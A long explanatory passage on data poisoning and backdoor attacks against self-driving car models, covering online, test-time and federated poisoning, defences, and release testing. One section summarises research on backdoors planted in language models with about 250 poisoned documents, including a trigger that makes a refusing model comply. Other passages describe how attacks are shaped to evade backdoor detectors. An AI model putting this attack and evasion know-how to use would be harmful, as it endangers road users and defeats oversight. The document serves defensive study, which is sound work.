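The paper reports overall accuracy but not which colours the network confused. This matters because a car that mistakes green for red stops needlessly, while one that mistakes red for green may drive into crossing traffic. In the order the researchers tested, a network that followed the billboards would take red for yellow, yellow for green and green for red. The paper also describes an attack that shows the dog at red lights instead, but gives no separate result for it.

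Patel and colleagues call their method online poisoning, but the experiment is closer to fleet learning, because people label the images and the cars go into service after retraining. Reviewing the labels would not reveal the attack, because all of them are correct. Testing on images from the same weeks would not reveal it either, because the dog would still appear with the green light. A car that inferred the colour from its driver's behaviour would be vulnerable to the same attack, and no one would review its images.

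The attack has practical limits. The billboards must follow the signals exactly while the cars collect data, and the network's input image must be wide enough to include them. A system that first located the lamp and then classified a tight crop around it would be much less likely to learn about dogs. The experiment ran entirely in a simulator and tested the classifier alone, without a map or a second sensor. The later work on active learning supports the general idea that correctly labelled new data can carry a backdoor, but it does not test billboards or show that the attack would work on a real street.

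### When the order of the examples matters

In ordinary training, the computer shuffles the dataset and goes through it many times, so the position of a false example hardly matters. An online learner usually takes each example once, in the order it arrives. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied how an attacker can exploit this order. They used linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary, and streams of 400 examples. Their attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could alter a limited number of examples.

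Altering one example changes every later version of the model. The attacker can calculate the size of this effect by following it through each later update, and then make the limited number of changes where they do the most harm. The best attacks usually altered examples near the end of the stream when the goal was to ruin only the final model, and often concentrated on the beginning when the goal was to ruin every version along the way. These attacks did more damage than flipping labels or using poison designed for an ordinary dataset.

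Not all the results count against learning in service. Wang and Chaudhuri found it easier to ruin the final model than to keep every version bad. A developer who trained a fleet model in a single pass over incoming data would face the easier attack, but could avoid it by storing and shuffling the data. Learners whose step size shrank quickly were especially vulnerable, because a few early examples had a lasting influence. Wang and Chaudhuri suggested averaging many recent versions of the model, but had not tested how well that would resist an attack.

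An attacker on a real street cannot know what a car will see next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that this ignorance may cost the attacker very little. They gave the attacker a cost to keep low at every step:

cost = λ × (distance between the model and the attacker's target) + (size of the change to the data)

The weight λ represents how much the attacker values success relative to the effort or risk of making large changes. At each step, the attacker predicts the upcoming data from what has already arrived, plans a series of changes, makes only the first, and then plans again. Engineers use the same procedure, called model predictive control, to run chemical plants.

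In the simplest test, the data formed two clusters centred on −1 and +1. The learner's estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. Without an attack, the attacker's total score over 500 steps, where lower is better, was 3,643. An attacker who considered only the next step reduced it to 3,372, while one who planned ahead reduced it to 1,265. Perfect knowledge of the future would have reduced it only to 1,256. The planning attacker made large changes early and then only small ones to keep the model near the target, so someone who started checking the data late would have seen little unusual.

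Unlike a person with a doctored sign, this attacker could alter every example in the stream and see the learner's parameters after every update. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) also considered a weaker, more realistic attacker, and found that an attack's success against common defences depended on how easy the underlying learning problem was.

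How often the attacker can act also matters. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) calls an attack frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to time, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed limit. Under assumptions about the noise in the data, the paper proves that a learner that checks batches against one another still converges if the number of poisoned batches grows more slowly than the total. A doctored sign on a commuter's daily route would be a frequent attack on the commuter's car, but an infrequent one on a car that passed it only once.

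### How quickly a stored sign can drift

A small example shows what the learning rate does. Suppose the car stores a prototype for each type of sign, an average of the features its network extracts from that sign at a distance. It classifies a new sign by finding the nearest prototype, and each time it becomes sure of a sign's type it updates the matching prototype:

m_new = (1 − α) m_old + α x

Here m is the prototype, x the latest sighting and α the learning rate. After n sightings, the original prototype has a weight of (1 − α)^n and the new sightings share the rest. With α = 0.01, the original prototype's weight after 69 sightings is 0.99^69, or about 50%. If all 69 sightings are poisoned, they make up half the prototype.

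Suppose the prototypes lie on a line, with stop at 0 and speed limit at 10. A worn stop sign at 3 is closer to stop, so the car classifies it correctly. An attacker then puts up speed-limit signs that look like stop signs from far away. Up close, the car recognises them as speed limits and gives the earlier, distant view the same label, so each sighting pulls the speed-limit prototype towards 0. After 51 sightings the prototype is just below 6, which makes the worn stop sign closer to speed limit than to stop, and after 69 it is at 5.

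A lower rate slows this down, but it slows useful learning by the same factor:

| Learning rate | Sightings until new examples have half the weight | Time at two sightings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 4 days |
| 0.01 | 69 | 5 weeks |
| 0.001 | 693 | 11 months |

If a city introduced a new sign design, a car with a rate of 0.001 would need most of a year to give it half the weight. It would also recover slowly from an attack, because sightings of genuine signs would move the prototype back at the same speed.

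The rate affects how fast the prototype moves but not where it settles, which depends on the share of poisoned sightings. If one speed-limit sighting in five is poisoned and the other four are normal, the prototype settles around 8 however long the attack lasts, and the car still classifies the worn stop sign correctly. If half are poisoned, it settles around 5. A low rate therefore protects well against a brief attack, but against a permanent sign on a quiet route it mostly delays the shift. Limiting how far the prototype may move from its released value would address this directly.

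### Attacks on test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation needs no labels, so an attacker can influence it with images alone. Cong, He and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, attacked four adaptation methods without seeing the target model's parameters or outputs. They trained a substitute model on similar data, used it to design misleading images, and fed those images to the target. In one test, ten such images reduced accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%. For a method that only updates running averages, adding random noise to an image was enough, without a substitute model.

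Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argued that earlier studies had overstated the danger of some attacks by giving the attacker unrealistic advantages. In their own tests, the attacker knew the original model but could not see its current parameters or other users' images, and had to mix poison into the normal stream. They measured errors on other users' images from CIFAR10-C, a set of small, artificially distorted pictures. The last column shows results for the most damaging of the seven attacks they compared, with the poison spread evenly through the stream.

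| Method | Error without an attack | Error under the most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 43.81% | No adaptation to attack |
| TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 45.20% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 26.80% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 18.34% |

TENT, a simple method that makes the model more confident in its own answers, performed far better than the frozen model before it was poisoned and far worse afterwards. Poisoning barely affected CoTTA, which still made less than half as many errors as the frozen model. One reason is that CoTTA is guided by a slow moving average of its own parameters, much like the prototype with a low rate. When the attacker concentrated the poison in short bursts, CoTTA's error reached 20.86%, still far below the frozen model's.

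Su and colleagues then added protections to the simplest method one at a time, against the attack that had raised its error to 73.86%. Ignoring images on which the model was very unsure reduced the error to 35.86%. Requiring consistent answers for altered copies of each image reduced it to 20.05%, and adding the slow average reduced it to 19.76%. These results suggest that adaptation can be at least partly defended, though the attack was not designed to get around this combination of protections.

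More recent attacks target selected images. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, made an adapting model misclassify about 90% of images containing a chosen trigger, while its other predictions stayed close to normal. This resembles a backdoor, but the attacker never touches the original training data. A monitor that only counts how often the model predicts each class would probably miss the attack.

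All three studies involve a shared service that adapts to images from many users at once. In Nguyen and Nguyen's attack, the attacker's images and the victim's must be in the same batch. A car that adapts only to its own cameras has no other users, so an attacker would have to make those cameras capture misleading images, in changing light and from a moving viewpoint. The digital results show which adaptation methods are fragile, but they do not measure how often a roadside attack would succeed.

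### Poisoned updates from other cars

Federated learning, in which cars send parameter changes instead of recordings, gives attackers another way to poison the model. The developer receives no images to review, and a person who controls a car can send any parameter changes they like. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) simulated 40 cars, four of them malicious, learning to predict their own path from camera images recorded in 14 European countries. In each of 30 rounds, the server picked ten cars at random, each of those cars trained on 60 new images, and the server averaged their models. At least one malicious car would take part in about 70% of rounds.

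The first attack was meant to ruin the shared model. Each malicious car trained an honest model, then a second one whose predictions were as bad as possible while its parameters stayed close to those of the honest one. Without a defence, the average prediction error rose from 3.1 to more than 300 billion. Discarding the most extreme parameter values before averaging still left an error of over 3 million. But when the server tested the updates on its own images and excluded the four that did the most harm, the error was 3.0. No developer would release a model with an error in the billions, so the main risk from this attack is wasted training.

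In the second attack, the malicious cars planted a backdoor by adding a red square to their training images and altering the correct path, for example by adding a turn at the end. The common defences were largely ineffective against it. Testing updates on ordinary images works as poorly here as it does for a backdoored sign classifier.

The researchers gave the defences the number of malicious cars in the fleet, which a real developer would not have. The test also favoured the attackers, who controlled four of the 40 cars. The same 10% share of a fleet of 3,000 would be 300 vehicles. If one company owned and maintained those vehicles as taxis, an attacker would probably have to break into their software on a large scale. With privately owned cars, some owners could tamper with their own, and a single software fault might let one person control many. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends the threat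 to systems in which each participant also adapts its model during use, so poison could enter through that adaptation too.

### Finding and removing the damage

A developer who discovers a poisoned fleet model can return every car to an earlier release within days, provided that release is clean, but a clean one may be hard to find. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes attacks that poison one round of training to damage what the model learns in later rounds, and tests six of them in 4,480 simulations on small image collections. If such an attack worked on a fleet model, engineers investigating a fault in the March release might have to search the data from January. They could do so only if they had kept the data and a record of which release used it.

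With online learning, only cars that passed the doctored sign often enough would have the fault, so the developer would face the same difficulty as in any recall of cars that have learned separately. Resetting a car would remove the fault, but if the sign were still on the owner's route, the car would start learning from it again on the next trip.

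## What keeps poisoned data out of a frozen model?

Freezing a model blocks one kind of poisoning, in which attackers send false examples to a released system that is still learning from its inputs. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists three services that attackers poisoned this way: the chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter, and VirusTotal, which identifies malicious software.

But freezing also preserves any fault the model learned before release, so the developer has to keep poisoned data out of the training set or find its effects in time.

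### From the car to the training set

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand published joint advice on protecting training data in NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, recommended it to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure in its *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). Much of the advice suits data from a fleet of cars, though neither document is a rule for carmakers.

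The developer first needs to check that nobody altered a car's recording on the way. The car can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes, and sign it with a secret key. The developer recalculates the hash on arrival and checks the signature. This reveals any tampering after the recording was made, but the signature is also valid if the camera recorded a doctored stop sign. For web pages without a trusted source, the agencies suggest accepting a caption only if it accompanies the same image on many websites. A fleet developer could similarly accept a sign only if several cars recorded it on different days. That might exclude a sticker that stayed up for an afternoon, but not billboards that changed in time with the traffic lights throughout the data collection.

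Data from suppliers can also be poisoned after it is published. Some public image collections are lists of web addresses, and anyone who buys an expired address can replace the picture behind it. According to the NSA guidance, an attacker can often buy enough addresses to poison such a collection for about $1,000, and sometimes for $60. If the publisher lists a hash for every picture, the developer can discard pictures that have changed.

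Hashes can't detect false labels chosen by the supplier's own annotator. To catch these, the developer can send a random sample of images to a second company to label, without showing it the first company's labels. In the earlier example, an attacker relabelled 390 stop signs in a set of 39,209 images, or 1%. A sample of 500 images would have a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one of them. If only 250 images in a million had false labels, a sample of 500 would have a 12% chance of including one, and the developer would need a sample of about 12,000 to reach 95%.

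One false label is weak evidence of poisoning, because honest annotators also make mistakes. But if the developer has a record of who labelled each image, it can check whether the errors come from one person or always give one type of sign the same wrong label. Relabelling cannot expose poisoned images whose labels are correct.

Once the data is in the developer's storage, access limits reduce the number of people who could alter it. The agencies also recommend a log that people can add to but not delete from, with each change signed by whoever made it. A resized or cropped picture counts as a new entry. Reviewers who inspect that entry instead of the original see the small picture the network will receive, in which the rectangles that Reif and colleagues hid with image shrinking are visible. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate and stops to audit the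 data if the check fails.

As a further safeguard, a developer can hold back a reference set of images that its own staff collected and labelled and that no supplier can see or edit. The developer can then train a model with and without a new batch of data and compare the two models on these images. NIST describes an early method that leaves out any example that lowers accuracy. This works against crude poisoning, but a backdoor hardly affects accuracy on clean images.

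The agencies' advice on telling an attack from a natural change is less useful for cars. They suggest that a slow decline in accuracy probably comes from changing conditions, and an abrupt decline from an attacker. But a backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy until its trigger appears, and an accidental error in a new release can reduce it abruptly.

### Filtering out suspicious examples

NIST groups poisoning attacks by the attacker's goals and access. Its taxonomy includes backdoors, attacks that ruin the whole model, and targeted attacks, which need no trigger and change the answer for only a few chosen inputs, such as the stop sign at one junction. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against" and recommends limiting access, recording where data came from and checking the data. Model poisoning alters the parameters directly, as the malicious cars in a federated fleet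 do. Most of the technical defences address backdoors.

One kind of filter flags examples that differ from others with the same label. Suppose the images labelled "speed limit" include 2,000 genuine speed limit signs and 390 stop signs with a yellow square. The developer trains a model on the full dataset, runs these images through it, and records how strongly each neuron near the output responds. The stop signs are red octagons, so they tend to produce a different pattern of responses. A clustering program uses these patterns to split the images into two groups, and a person inspects the smaller one. If that group contains poison, the developer deletes it and retrains the model from scratch.

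NIST reports that such filters work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and worse against stealthier attacks. They also failed against backdoors planted in malware detectors using correctly labeled data. In the sign example, if the yellow square were on a genuine speed-limit sign, there would be no stop signs for the clustering to separate.

NIST cites research showing that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. If one town mounts a small yellow plate under its speed-limit signs, the plate is a genuine clue to the label, and an attacker's yellow square has the same statistical relationship to it. One proposed filter assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, but an attacker could try to make that assumption false.

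### Searching a trained model and repairing it

A developer who cannot find the poison in the data can look for its effect in the model. A trigger search takes each type of sign k in turn and looks for the smallest change q that makes the model read other signs as k:

minimise over q: average of L(f_θ(x + q), k) + λ × size(q)

The first part is low when the model labels the changed images as k, and the second penalises large changes. Suppose the smallest pattern that works covers a quarter of the picture for 42 of the 43 German sign types, but only 3% for "speed limit". That difference suggests a backdoor, and the smaller pattern shows roughly what the trigger looks like.

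The search looks for a fixed pattern in a fixed place, and NIST expects it to have trouble detecting triggers that spread across the image or change with its content. The coloured camera filter that Jiang and colleagues used changes every pixel, so it may not stand out as an unusually small pattern. Another approach is to train a second model to recognise backdoored models, but this requires thousands of trained models as examples.

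After finding a backdoor, the developer can discard the model or try to repair it by retraining on clean data. Retraining can fail, as the earlier three-sign classifier shows. Images without a yellow square give the classifier's extra parameters a gradient of zero, so even a million clean images would leave the backdoor intact. In a real network, catastrophic forgetting may gradually erase a backdoor during clean training, but the developer cannot be sure how long that will take.

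Repair is much easier if the search has recovered the trigger, because the developer can then train the model on correctly labeled images of stop signs with the trigger added. In the example, one training step on such an image raises the probability of "stop" for a marked stop sign from 26% to 54%. Another repair removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since the neurons that respond to the trigger may be among them. Removing them could also make the model worse at reading signs that are rare in the clean images.

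### Training fifty models and letting them vote

Unlike filters and searches, the defence in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee against a limited number of poisoned examples. It divides the training data into k separate groups and trains one model on each. A fixed calculation on each image, such as the sum of its pixel values, determines its group, so adding one image cannot move the others to different groups. All k models then classify each sign, and the system picks the type with the most votes.

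Adding or removing one training image changes only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading type to the runner-up, which shrinks the gap between them by two. If n₁ models vote for the leader and n₂ for the runner-up, the leader is sure to win after r additions or removals as long as:

n₁ − r > n₂ + r, so r < (n₁ − n₂) / 2

Suppose 38 of 50 models classify a sign as "stop", nine as "speed limit" and three as something else. Then r must be below 14.5. After 14 hostile additions, "stop" still wins by 24 votes to 23, but a 15th could reverse the result. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different group, so the guarantee for this sign covers up to seven altered images.

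The method lowers accuracy because each model trains on so little data. Levine and Feizi tested it on the 39,209 German training images. With 50 groups, each model gets about 784 images, an average of 18 for each type of sign. The last column of the table gives the number of changes that the vote provably withstands for at least half of the test signs.

| What the attacker can change | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
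|---|---|---|---|
| Any images and labels | 50 | 89.20% | 20 |
| Any images and labels | 100 | 55.90% | 4 |
| Labels only | 50 | 97.09% | 25 |
| Labels only | 400 | 95.80% | 176 |

With 89.20% accuracy, the vote misreads about one sign in nine, compared with one in 35 for the single network that Reif and colleagues trained on clean data. Doubling the number of models reduces both accuracy and protection, because the individual models become so inaccurate that they rarely agree.

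The second version assumes that the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and uses labels only from its own group. This version loses much less accuracy and would suit a developer who trusts its recordings but not its annotation company. It does not cover an attacker who also adds yellow squares to the images.

Even the strongest of these guarantees covers too few changes for the attacks on traffic signs. The 390 marked and relabelled stop signs count as 780 changes, while a vote among 50 models can never guarantee its result against more than 25. The vote might still be right, but there would be no proof. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that for smaller attacks the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not already fool models trained on clean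 data.

Better voting schemes may not help much. According to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, this voting method comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection when it uses the most data-efficient models. Large gains would then have to come from models that learn a sign from fewer examples. A car would also have to run 50 networks on every image, and voting works better for naming a sign than for choosing a path.

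### The 2025 study of traffic signs

Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, reported much higher figures for both an attack and its defences. Their attack adds a faint pattern to the training images, a different one for each type of sign, and leaves the labels correct. It works by making training too easy:

minimise over θ and δ: L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with no pixel of δ larger than ε

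The attacker alternately adjusts the pattern δ and the parameters θ to lower the loss, until the network gets 99% of the training images right. A network trained on these images learns that a faint pattern means "stop" and learns little about the sign itself. Real signs lack the pattern, so the network misreads them.

The researchers used a German set of 31,367 training images and 7,842 test images, covering 43 types of sign, and a Chinese set of 3,336 training images and 834 test images, covering 58 types. They designed the patterns on ResNet18, a common image network, and attacked the same kind of network, so the attacker knew the target's network type. Networks trained on clean data scored 99.90% on the German signs and 98.56% on the Chinese ones.

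| Signs | Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 levels | Accuracy after the attack | Accuracy with the mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4 | 52.10% | 99.86% |
| German | 8 | 22.38% | 99.59% |
| German | 16 | 10.6% | 96.05% |
| Chinese | 4 | 70.26% | 98.32% |
| Chinese | 8 | 45.44% | 98.32% |
| Chinese | 16 | 25.18% | 98.08% |

The mitigation disrupts the patterns before training. It picks one of three changes at random (removing colour, shifting brightness and hue, or inverting the picture), applies it to all the training images and trains the network. If accuracy on clean images is still too low, it adds a second altered copy of the data and trains again. Removing colour was enough against the two weaker attacks on German signs, but the strongest attack required all three changes. Adversarial training, which trains on deliberately disturbed images and takes more computation, reached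 91.52% accuracy against the strongest attack.

They also trained a small network to label each image "poisoned" or "clean". Half of its training and test images carried the patterns, and it labeled 99.11% to 99.97% of the test images correctly, depending on the strength of the attack.

The attack works only if the attacker poisons the entire training set. When Hapuarachchi and colleagues left 5% of the images clean, accuracy rose above 90% without any mitigation. A developer who mixes in a modest number of its own recordings would therefore defeat most of the attack. Developers also need clean reference data to know when to stop the mitigation, and any developer with such data would notice an accuracy of 10.6% at once. Because the researchers used the same clean images to decide when to stop training and to report the result, the 96.05% may be slightly too high.

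The detector learned from labelled examples of the one attack it had to find, and the study did not test it on backdoors. Also, if poisoned images were rare, many of the images it flagged would be clean. If 1% of a million images were poisoned and the detector classified 99.11% of both the poisoned and the clean images correctly, it would flag about 9,900 poisoned images and 8,800 clean ones.

### When the attacker knows the defence

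A defence that works against known attacks may fail against an attack designed to defeat it. This has already happened with evasion attacks. NIST reports that one group of researchers broke 13 published defences and another bypassed ten detection methods.

Backdoor detectors have similar weaknesses. One detector, STRIP, runs while the model is in use and blends each incoming image with several others. A normal stop sign then gets uncertain answers, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same answer. *TED-LaST* (2025) describes how attackers can shape a backdoor so that images with the trigger produce about as much uncertainty as normal ones, and how they can weaken two other detectors of this kind. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for traces of a backdoor in the last part of a network. Its developers tested it against two attacks designed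 to evade it, training 240 backdoored models for each attack on German road signs and a set of small everyday pictures called CIFAR-10. Both attacks partly evaded the scanner.

Hiding a backdoor can weaken the attack considerably, though. One of those two attacks froze the last part of a clean network and planted the backdoor elsewhere, which reduced both the model's accuracy and the attack's success. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) found the same trade-off in models that locate objects in a picture. The clearest figures come from *SpecGuard* (2026), which tested language models. An attacker who knew the detector could keep the backdoor fully effective, but the detector still ranked a triggered request as more suspicious than a normal one about 92% of the time. When the attacker pushed detection close to chance, the backdoor's success rate fell to 23%, then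 6%, then zero.

*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses a separate, general image model to filter the training data, with partial success. When an informed attacker poisoned 5% of the data, many poisoned images got past the filter, but these carried only weak triggers. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) adds a side branch that absorbs whatever the network learns fastest, which usually includes the trigger. When the attacker tried to slow that learning down, the defence still cut the backdoor's success rate on marked CIFAR-10 images from 99.99% to zero and raised accuracy on clean images from 88.23% to 94.49%.

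These results show that informed attackers do not always succeed, but the people who build a defence usually also design the attacks on it, and an outsider with more time might do better. On the other hand, several of the attacks require control of the training procedure. The supplier of a finished, pretrained model could freeze part of the network or add a term to its loss during training, but a company that only sells labelled images to a carmaker could not.

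### Poison in a pretrained model

Other organisations trained many of the general models that developers adapt for driving, using enormous amounts of text and pictures. The NSA guidance advises buyers of such models to ask for a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. The certificate cannot cover poison that the supplier failed to notice.

People used to assume that the size of these datasets gave some protection. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.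 Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training text included 250 poisoned documents, but not when it included 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's. The researchers also adapted an existing model to refuse harmful requests and planted a trigger that made it comply. Here too, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

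A carmaker therefore can't treat a huge training set as evidence that a pretrained model is free of backdoors. This finding also weakens the agencies' suggestion, made five months earlier, that developers can add clean data until it outnumbers the poison. An attacker could plausibly place 250 documents. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training set, by timing edits to land just before a public copy is made.

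The study tested only text, and Anthropic describes the planted faults as simple and low-stakes, so it does not show that 250 pictures could make a car ignore a stop sign. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour needs more poisoned data. The trigger would also have to reach the model. According to Liu and colleagues, early experiments gave a language model written descriptions of a simplified traffic scene, while later driving models take camera images directly. In a car using one of these later models, a trigger phrase from the web would do nothing unless it appeared in the model's instructions or the model could read it in the scene.

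The backdoor would also have to survive the adaptation to driving. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model from English to German slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the full training that turns a raw language model into a product, and earlier studies of that question disagree. Mao and colleagues found that training on driving data can erase much of what a general model knew, and it might erase a backdoor too. But the fault in the American sign detector partly survived retraining on Swedish signs.

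An attacker who poisons the driving data itself avoids this obstacle. The graffiti attack by Wang and colleagues poisoned 2.5% of that data. If a fixed number of poisoned examples turned out to be enough in driving data too, regardless of the dataset's size, a supplier could hide them far more easily in a large dataset.

Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poison first. The developer can then inspect the data and the model with methods the attacker may not have foreseen. NIST describes poison forensics, which traces a fault discovered in service back to the training examples that caused it. A carmaker that downloaded a pretrained model would need the original supplier's training data to do this.

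## How is a retrained model checked before it reaches the cars?

A developer can seldom be certain that its training data was clean, or that retraining on clean data did no damage, so it also has to check the finished model for faults. Suppose a developer's cars were failing to recognise stop signs with a reflective border, and it has retrained its sign classifier to correct this. It now wants to install the new version in several thousand cars without introducing a new fault.

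Waymo has described its release checks in unusual detail. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written by Waymo's safety staff, sets out twelve criteria for reviewing each candidate release. The company applies the same analysis to safety-relevant software updates as it did to its first driverless service, according to a statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025). An internal steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision, according to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025). Favarò and colleagues don't give the pass marks, so outsiders know what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be.

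### Tests before the model drives in traffic

The developer first records exactly which version it is about to test. Favarò and colleagues define a candidate as a particular combination of hardware and software, in a particular vehicle, for a particular use. For the sign classifier, the record would include a hash of the parameter file, the training data and settings, and the versions of the surrounding software. If someone swaps a component after the tests, the hashes no longer match. The record cannot show whether the model drives well, but investigators depend on it later. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, investigated Waymo's behaviour around school buses, it asked which software version each car was running at each incident. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) also requested the version before and after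 every relevant change since March 2020.

Next, the developer runs the new classifier on a fixed test set, the same labelled images it used for the old version, so a difference in the results can be attributed to the model. This quickly reveals broad damage such as forgetting, but it misses problems with anything the images do not contain. The score also starts to overstate the model's performance if engineers keep using the same images to choose among dozens of candidates, so a careful developer keeps a second set unused until the end.

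The developer replays past incidents by feeding recorded sensor data from crashes, near misses and missed signs into the new model and checking its response. Replay can detect the return of an old fault, but the recorded traffic does not respond to what the new model does. If the new model brakes two seconds earlier than the old one, the car behind still moves as it did in the recording, and from then on the replay no longer shows what would have happened.

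In a simulation, other road users can respond to what the car does, and developers can test situations too dangerous to stage. Waymo predicts each candidate model's collision rate by combining real crashes with simulated versions of crashes and near misses. It compares that rate with those of human drivers and its own earlier releases. It also simulates conflicts started by another road user, and compares the candidate's response with that of a modeled driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger.

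A simulation misses whatever the simulator gets wrong. Waymo builds its driving model, its simulator and the Critic that grades the driving from one large shared model, so all three could have the same errors. If the shared model had never learned what the fold-out stop arm on a school bus means, the simulator might leave the arm out and the Critic might not flag a car that drove past one. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility is a reason to have some tests that do not depend on the shared model.

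Tests on a closed track use real cameras, brakes and sunlight. Testers might discover that glare from the stop sign's reflective border hides the word "stop", or that the new model runs too slowly on the car's computer. But each run takes minutes, so testers might complete only 100 in a day. Even if the car passed all 100, a failure rate of up to about 3% would still be plausible under the rule of three.

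### Five new errors in a thousand cases

Suppose the old classifier made 20 errors on 1,000 test images and the new one makes 10. Accuracy has risen from 98% to 99%. Comparing the two models image by image gives more detail:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 975 | 5 |
| **Old model wrong** | 15 | 5 |

The new model corrected 15 of the old model's errors, kept five and added five. The five new errors are regressions, meaning that the old model handled those cases correctly. A standard statistical test would not flag them, because it measures the overall balance of improvements and regressions. If the two were equally likely, at least 15 of the 20 changed answers would be improvements only about 2% of the time, so the new model appears to be better.

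Suppose the five regressions are all on stop signs and every other error is a misread speed limit. About 2% of the signs in the German collection are stop signs, so 1,000 images would include about 20. The old model read all 20 correctly, and the new one misreads a quarter of them.

How bad this is depends on how much harm each error can cause. If a misread speed limit counts as one unit of harm and a missed stop sign as w units, the old model's errors add up to 20 units and the new model's to 5 + 5w, so the new model is worse whenever w is greater than 3. A car that misses a stop sign may enter a junction in front of crossing traffic, which is probably far more than three times as dangerous as driving at a slightly wrong speed. If w were 50, halving the number of errors would have raised the total harm from 20 to 255 units. People have also adjusted to what the old version did well. A supervising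 driver who has watched the car stop at the same junction every day for a year will be less ready to brake if the new version doesn't stop there.

The developer therefore needs to count regressions separately for each type of sign and have someone review each regression. It could refuse any release with a regression on a stop sign, a red light or a pedestrian, and tolerate a few elsewhere. Forbidding all regressions would block almost every update, since retraining usually changes some answers. The test set also needs many more stop signs than a sample of ordinary driving would contain. A model that reads 20 out of 20 stop signs correctly could still misread up to 14% of stop signs in general, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 stop signs without an error.

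Favarò and colleagues divide collision-avoidance scenarios into groups, such as conflicts with other vehicles or with pedestrians and cyclists, and set a minimum score for each group. Better results in conflicts with cars therefore cannot make up for a failing score in conflicts with cyclists. Within a group, though, they combine scenarios where the candidate does better than the reference driver with those where it does worse, so an improvement in one scenario could still offset a regression in another. For traffic rules, they also set minimum scores by group, measure how often the car obeys the most important rules, and examine a sample of events individually.

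### Why a backdoor passes

Counting regressions can only catch failures on cases in the test, so the earlier test on unmarked stop signs missed the backdoor. Increasing that test from 1,000 unmarked images to a million would measure the model's ordinary errors more precisely, but would not show how it handles marked signs.

Testing can even favour a backdoored model if the developer tests on a random part of the training data. Suppose the test set has 1,000 images, including ten of stop signs with a yellow square that a supplier has falsely labelled "speed limit". A backdoored model gives the false label for those ten and is marked correct, while a clean model recognises the stop signs and is marked wrong. If the two do equally well on the other images, the backdoored model scores one percentage point higher, so the developer would prefer it. The developer can avoid this problem by using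 reference images that its own staff collected and labelled.

The developer can also add stickers to copies of its test images. Ten colours, five shapes, four sizes and nine positions give 1,800 ways to place a sticker on a sign. Applying each of them to the 270 stop signs in the German test set produces 486,000 images, which a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second can process in about eight minutes. Testers can do this without knowing the attacker's plan, because a small sticker shouldn't change the meaning of a sign. Clean models also make mistakes on such images, but a backdoor tends to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. If the previous release predates the suspicious data, testers can run both versions and look for stickers that affect only the new one.

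A test like this would have a good chance of finding the yellow square from BadNets. It would miss fluorescent ink, a particular pattern of chipped paint or a manoeuvre by several surrounding cars, because none of these is on the list. Passing therefore rules out, at most, the tested patterns and close variants. The developer should keep the list secret from its suppliers and change it between releases, or an attacker could choose a pattern that isn't on it. Under Waymo's cybersecurity criterion, reviewers are asked to consider how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do, but the criterion does not specifically mention poisoned training data.

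### From shadow mode to the whole fleet

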